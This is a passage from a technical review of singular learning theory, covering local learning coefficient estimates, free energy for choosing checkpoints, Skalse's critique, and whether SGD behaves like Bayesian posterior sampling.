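Their theory predicts that the number of bits needed per weight is about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated increase in loss. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives at most half a bit, although a weight with only two possible values already takes one bit. The formula is for small increases in loss, and 0.5 nats is too large because it lowers the typical probability that the model gives to the right token by 39 per cent. The theory explains the direction of the relationship, but the close linear fit is an empirical finding.

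Urdshals and colleagues present the result as an independent check that LLC estimates are meaningful in large transformers. It does serve that purpose, but it doesn't test generalisation. Later checkpoints had higher LLCs, yet they normally predict text better in language models, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest LLC would tend to favour less trained ones. The free energy accounts for this because a lower loss can outweigh a higher LLC.

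Many language models are trained in a single pass through the data. Each batch is new to the network, so the training loss on it, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. *Why you don’t overfit, and don’t need Bayes* (2024) shows that ordinary training in this setting optimises the same objective as Bayesian inference, the expected test loss. A complexity penalty can't improve much on the training loss as a predictor of loss on similar text, but it could still be informative about how a model behaves on other kinds of data.

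Watanabe's theory also predicts that, if $\lambda$ is fixed, the excess test loss should shrink like $1/n$, but measured scaling laws for large networks usually show a slower decline. Rosso and colleagues looked for similar laws in the uncertainty of image classifiers and language models. The uncertainty often followed a power law, but the exponent varied with the architecture and the method. In one set-up, the part of the uncertainty that should shrink with more data grew instead. Several of their fits use only four sample sizes, from a quarter of the training set to all of it, which is a narrow range for establishing a power law. They derive a connection with $\lambda$ only for linear models, so the measurements don't test Watanabe's formula for networks.

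### Choosing a checkpoint for fine-tuning

In 2024, Michael Munn and Susan Wei proposed using the free energy to choose which checkpoint of a pretrained network to fine-tune. Developers often train a network on a large general dataset and later fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific one. They may have to choose a checkpoint before they know the later task. Munn and Wei argue for the one with the lowest local free energy on the later task, since many of the parameters near it do well on that task. Because the later data are not yet available, they use the free energy on the pretraining data as a substitute.

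The substitute makes sense if the two datasets overlap. If the loss is never negative and every example is at most $M$ times as likely in the later task as in pretraining, then at any parameter the expected loss on the later task is at most $M$ times the expected pretraining loss. If we ignore sampling noise, the local free energy for $n$ examples of the later task is therefore no higher than for $Mn$ pretraining examples. If the later task makes up one per cent of the pretraining data, $M$ is 100. If it involves classes that never appeared in pretraining, $M$ is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

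In Munn and Wei's experiments with image classifiers, checkpoints with a lower free energy did better after fine-tuning. They produced different checkpoints by varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum, so the doubts about the ResNet18 results apply here as well. Predicting performance after fine-tuning is still a better use for such a measure than predicting ordinary test accuracy. Two checkpoints with the same test loss in pretraining may respond differently to fine-tuning, and a held-out set from the pretraining data would not show this. If a small sample of data from the later task is available, fine-tuning on it is a more direct test.

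### Larger comparisons and held-out data

Most of these studies examine one or two measures in a single family of networks. In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, so differences in that loss could not explain the results. Several measures based on the size of the weights correlated with generalisation in the opposite direction to the one expected. Some of the best predictors were sharpness measures taken from PAC-Bayes bounds. These measure how much random noise can be added to the weights before the loss rises by a set amount. The LLC estimator is similar, but it fixes the temperature of the noise and measures the rise in loss.

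Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that averages over many settings hide failures. They examined each measure's worst cases and found that measures with good average correlations could fail badly when particular settings changed. The newer measures have the same weakness. The last-layer free energy ranked ordinary image classifiers well but not vision transformers, and the learning capacity was almost unrelated to test loss on text. Both large comparisons predate the LLC, which needs a similar test with several architectures, matched training losses, and the Hessian trace as a competing measure.

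If new data will resemble the training data, a held-out set is hard to improve on as a test of generalisation. With 10,000 held-out images and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. In the learning-rate experiment on ResNet18, each LLC estimate took 3,000 sampling steps with batches of 2,048 images, equivalent to about 123 passes through the training set. Estimating the LLC at 30 checkpoints took about 12 times as many gradient computations as the training run.

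The Laplace estimate is more clearly useful for tuning a separate prior for every layer, because tuning them with a validation set would take far too many training runs. Immer and colleagues also recommend it for data that change over time, where a validation set may be unavailable.

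## Does the Bayesian theory apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. Engineers instead run SGD or a variant and keep only the final weights. The theory applies to such a network only if averaging would change its predictions little and the optimiser reaches different solutions with roughly the probabilities the posterior assigns to them.

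### Which error equals λ/n

Levine points out that Watanabe's formula $\mathbb{E}[G_n]\approx\lambda/n$ gives the error of the posterior average, so the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for SGD.

If we predict with a single parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior, Watanabe's formula for the expected error is $(\lambda+\nu)/n$. The extra constant $\nu$, called the singular fluctuation, is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the training examples and averaged over data sets, in the limit of large $n$. In a regular model, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both $d/2$, so a single draw has twice the expected error of averaging predictions over the posterior.

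In a singular model, the error of the best-fitting parameter is also generally larger than $\lambda/n$. In Watanabe and Amari's network, $\sum_j ab_je_j(x)$ with $N$ fixed functions $e_j$, the Bayesian error was about $1/(2n)$ when the true function was zero. The products $ab_j$ can form any set of $N$ small coefficients, so the best fit is ordinary least squares, with an expected error of $N/(2n)$. Gradient descent reaches this fit from almost every starting point, because every other stationary point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some direction. With ten functions, the trained network's expected error is therefore ten times $\lambda/n$, even though the model satisfies all of Watanabe's assumptions. No comparable formula covers an optimiser that stops early or picks one of many perfect fits.

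### Skalse's criticism

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory would not explain generalisation even if training were exactly Bayesian. A network that can fit random labels can represent many functions that fit its training data, and far more of these fail elsewhere than generalise. Training usually finds one that generalises, and Skalse wanted to know why the network's parameters favour such functions. In Watanabe's theory, the posterior comes to favour parameters with a low learning coefficient, but the theory doesn't establish that these parameters compute simple functions or that the functions suit real problems. Skalse added that success with unlimited data needs no special explanation, since classical learning theory guarantees it for any model of limited capacity that fits its training data as well as it can.

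His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15} .$$

Suppose the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant is the simplest. Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more parameters can change without affecting the function. The learner would then favour the most complicated of the five. He noted that the same construction works with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 examples.

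The claim about the learning coefficient is wrong, but the conclusion still holds. With enough different inputs to determine all five polynomial coefficients, each coefficient adds ½ to $\lambda$, whether its true value is zero or one, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for all five functions. (With only the one example, the local coefficient is ½ at every exact fit.) The functions differ in multiplicity. A product of $k$ parameters has multiplicity $k$ where its value is zero and 1 elsewhere, which gives $m = 11$ for $x^4$ and $m = 7$ for the constant. If every parameter has a standard normal prior, the functions whose coefficients are all within 0.1 of those of $x^4$ have about 40 times the prior probability of those equally close to the constant. One example that both functions fit hardly changes this ratio. In Lau and colleagues' model with the weight $w^8$, the more complicated function, a random lookup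 table, has a lower $\lambda$ than the identity.

Skalse also doubted that the most singular points dominate the posterior in ReLU networks. With the loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$, which isn't analytic, the best parameters form two crossing lines, but the posterior spreads evenly along them. On the square $[-1,1]^2$, about 10 per cent of the posterior mass lies within 0.1 of the crossing point in both coordinates, however much data there is. For the analytic loss $a^2b^2$, the share was 42 per cent at a million examples and still rising.

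### The replies

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, separated the question of how overparameterised models can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first, apart from open questions about infinite data, relatively finite variance and the gap between SGD and the posterior. He agreed that it was far from answering the second, but said it reduced it to why networks have a low $\lambda$ on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet's concession settles the main point in Skalse's favour. The reduction is still useful, but it applies only to Bayesian predictions, and only once there is enough data for $\lambda$ to matter.

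Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's statement that the theory ignores the prior and the map from parameters to functions. He argued that the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, and that the counterexample works only because of its unusual map. Forré is right about the definition, but any smooth prior that is positive at the best parameters gives the same $\lambda$, so the prior usually affects only the bounded remainder. The theory also takes the map as given and doesn't explain why the maps of neural networks should suit real data. Forré added that $\lambda/n$ is a satisfying answer for Bayesian learning, but that Skalse was asking about a single network trained by SGD on limited data. That seems a fair description of the disagreement.

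The polynomial model's redundancies vary from place to place, as a network's do. The settings with $\theta_2\theta_3 = c$ form a smooth curve when $c \neq 0$ and two crossing lines when $c = 0$, much as a hidden unit becomes redundant when its outgoing weight reaches zero. Another participant called the model pathological because its redundancies, unlike a network's, are the same everywhere, but was wrong about this.

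The best reply was that a simple function is one that a small network can compute. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and we fit one with four, the spare unit makes the best parameters more degenerate and lowers $\lambda$. Skalse answered that this assumes the inductive bias of networks matches the world. But part of the reply is a theorem, since Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks depends on the number of parameters in the true network, however large the model is. The remaining assumption is that small networks describe real data well, and every explanation of generalisation needs some assumption about the data.

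Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is that most parameter settings of a network compute simple functions, and that SGD finds each function about as often as randomly sampling parameters would. He therefore doesn't object to treating SGD as Bayesian, although many other critics do.

### Is SGD a posterior sampler?

Langevin dynamics samples from the posterior by adding noise to gradient descent, equally strong in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would do the same, at a temperature set by its noise, if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere. Real gradient noise varies with both direction and position. For instance, when a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. *Stochastic Gradient Descent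 as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune SGD with a constant learning rate so that its movements around one optimum approximate the posterior there, but this doesn't determine which optimum it reaches. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the idea that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. Even Langevin dynamics would need unrealistically long runs to do so, and SGD also departs from the posterior on small scales.

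SGD might still find functions with roughly their Bayesian posterior probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network up to a million times from different starting points. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$ possible functions. For the Bayesian probabilities, they used a Gaussian process, the limit of the network's prior as its width becomes infinite.

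The probabilities of reaching a given function by SGD and by Bayesian sampling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. Average test error was 1.88 per cent with SGD and 1.61 per cent with Bayesian sampling. The two methods also agreed, though less closely in some cases, for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

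The test is easier to pass than it looks. Both methods label about 98 of the 100 images correctly, and Mingard and colleagues found that some images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are nearly independent. Any two methods that tend to get the same images wrong will therefore often produce the same labels. The test can still detect differences. An infinite-width approximation to gradient descent had a similar error of 1.69 per cent, but missed functions that made up a third of the SGD runs.

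A more direct method, called guess and check, is to draw random weights until they fit the training data. This gives exact posterior samples for a finite network, but it is practical only with tiny data sets, because random labels match those of 32 examples in two classes about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Peleg and Hein used it in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), with at most 32 examples, and found that SGD generalised better. Widening the network improved generalisation with SGD but not with guess and check. Yang and colleagues, who used larger data sets and simulation methods from molecular dynamics, found instead that in many of their models, most weight settings with low training loss generalised about as well as the SGD solutions, or better.

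Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. To count the weight settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy, their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and penalises moves to combinations it has already visited often. Once it visited all combinations about equally, they could calculate the counts from the accumulated penalties. Across three architectures and two data sets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This is the best available reconciliation, but 600 images is a small training set, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

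More data may not be enough if the network is wide. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices must recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. They proved that as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. For linear networks, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the matrix. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from a small starting point does recover the matrix in such cases. This is a clear counterexample to treating SGD as a posterior sampler in general, and it arises in the infinite-width limit that Mingard and colleagues used.

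Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the number of layers grows in linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights. A product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so the prior of a deep network favours low-rank solutions.

### Training stages and Bayesian phase transitions

Even if SGD doesn't sample from the posterior, it might pass through the same solutions in the same order as the posterior does. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* tests this in a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. The weights assign each input a vector in the plane, and at some stationary points of the loss these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents five of the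 inputs when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon's LLC is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three more parameters, two for the sixth arrow and one for its bias. As in the earlier example of competing regions, the posterior should therefore put more weight on the pentagon when data are scarce and on the hexagon when they are plentiful. The free energy formula predicted the change at about 600 examples. In samples from the posterior, with ten data sets at each size, it occurred between 600 and 700. Murfet cites this result as a sign that the formula can work with modest amounts of data. That reading is fair for this network, although the sampled arrangements were hard to classify below 400 examples.

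With 1,000 training examples, SGD's loss stayed level near these stationary points, then dropped suddenly as the estimated LLC rose. But no observed run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Runs moved instead to the pentagon with a constant guess, which has the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss. Judging by the free-energy terms that grow with sample size, that arrangement has no more posterior probability than the hexagon at any sample size.

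Chen, Lau and their co-authors therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They conjectured that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the new solution overtakes the old one in the posterior at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because any transition that lowers the loss and raises the LLC has such a sample size if the other terms are small. They also started many of the runs near a high-loss arrangement chosen to produce transitions.

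Training can also get stuck in a poor minimum where the posterior would not. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares Bayesian theory with networks trained by the Adam optimiser and finds agreement, but only after discarding runs that ended in poor minima. The order in which we take the limits of long training time and zero noise explains this. Training has time to leave poor minima if we wait long enough at each positive noise level before reducing the noise, but it may never leave if we remove the noise first.

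### Noise along the bottom of a valley

SGD can keep moving after it has fitted the training data, so the noise could carry it towards more singular solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analysed this motion for the equation

$$dX_t = -\beta\nabla V(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_t ,$$

where $V\ge0$ is an analytic training loss, $B_t$ is random motion of equal strength in every direction, and $\beta$ is large. The process starts at a perfect fit, where $V = 0$.

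Take $V = a^2b^2$, the excess loss of the two-weight network, and start on the line $b=0$. The gradient quickly pulls $b$ back whenever noise pushes it away from zero, but $a$ can drift. The valley is steeper where $|a|$ is larger, so the small fluctuations in $b$ push $a$ towards the origin. Averaging over those fluctuations gives

$$da \approx -\frac1a\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB .$$

The pull toward the origin grows without limit as the process approaches it, and in the limit of large $\beta$ the process stops on reaching it. Starting from $a=1$, the process has an even chance of reaching the origin by time 0.36. For $V = a^{2k_1}b^{2k_2}$ with $k_1>k_2$, a process that starts on the line $b=0$ moves to the line $a=0$, which has the lower LLC, and then keeps moving randomly along it.

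In general, Larsson sorts the perfect fits into classes by LLC, then by multiplicity. He derives a candidate for the limiting motion within each class, which continues until the process meets a class with a lower LLC or a higher multiplicity. This suggests how noisy training could find singular solutions without jumping between distant regions. However, he proves that the mathematical forms describing the motion converge, but not that the motion itself does, and he leaves open how to join the motions from different classes.

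The limit may also poorly describe behaviour at finite noise. With $\beta$ at one million, a process that stays in the square $[-1,1]^2$ would spend only the same 42 per cent of its time near the centre, even in the long run. Larsson's results don't cover ReLU networks or the uneven noise of SGD. They also concern the singularities of the training loss on one data set, whereas $\lambda$ describes the expected loss.

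Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the parameters with low loss are the pores. Late in training, the distance that the weights travel grows more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. They describe this distance as

$$R(t) \propto t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}, \qquad d_{\text{walk}} = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC and the spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how quickly SGD reaches new parameters. If $\lambda = 50$ and $d_s = 40$, travelling four times as far takes 32 times as long, compared with 16 times in ordinary diffusion. They take the formula for $d_{\text{walk}}$ from the physics of porous materials and don't derive it from the training of networks.

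From this model they conclude that SGD settles into a distribution proportional to $e^{-\gamma L_n(w)/D}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the gradient and $D$ that of the diffusion. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. But the result follows from assuming that diffusion is equally strong in all directions, the condition the 2017 work had already identified, and doesn't need fractal geometry. The derivation also requires $D$, and hence the LLC, to be constant across the region, so it can't predict how often SGD would end up in a region with a low LLC rather than one with a high LLC.

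### Opposing staircases

Deep linear networks may be the easiest place to compare Bayesian learning and gradient descent exactly. A two-layer linear network trained from small, suitably aligned weights learns each singular value of its target separately. The learned part $a$ of a singular value $s$ follows $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s-a)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $\tau=1$ and a starting value of 0.001, a singular value of 2 is half learned at time 1.9 and a singular value of 1 at time 3.5. When these times are far apart, the loss falls in steps, with a long plateau near a saddle before each drop.

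The staircase appears even without noise, so it is not evidence that training samples from a posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) says it is unclear whether the randomness of SGD affects which solutions it tends to find or only reduces the computation needed for training.

In an open problem called "opposing staircases", Levine asks whether some measure of complexity from the Bayesian theory steps up as the loss steps down. The LLC as it stands can't be that measure, because its definition requires a minimum. Near a saddle, some parameters have a lower loss, so the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Levine suggests a two-sided exponent, based on the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's. He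 also proposes running the usual LLC estimator along the staircase as a first check. In the polygon experiments, that estimator gave negative values at some highly singular points, though it still ranked them correctly.

The two-sided exponent can't produce the staircase. The loss rises in some directions from a saddle and falls in others, so the parameters with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The thickness of the layer of parameters within $\varepsilon$ of that loss shrinks no faster than $\varepsilon$, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle. In a two-layer linear network it is exactly 1, however many singular values the network has learned.

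We get a rising sequence if we compare functions instead of losses. At each saddle the network computes a matrix of rank $r$, and we can measure the volume of nearby parameters that compute almost the same matrix. The exponent of this volume is the learning coefficient for a true matrix of rank $r$, known from reduced-rank regression. With three inputs, three hidden units and five outputs, it rises from 4.5 to 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 as the network learns each singular value. To solve Levine's problem, we would still have to show that this exponent controls Bayesian generalisation at the corresponding stage, when the true matrix has a higher rank than the matrix learned so far.
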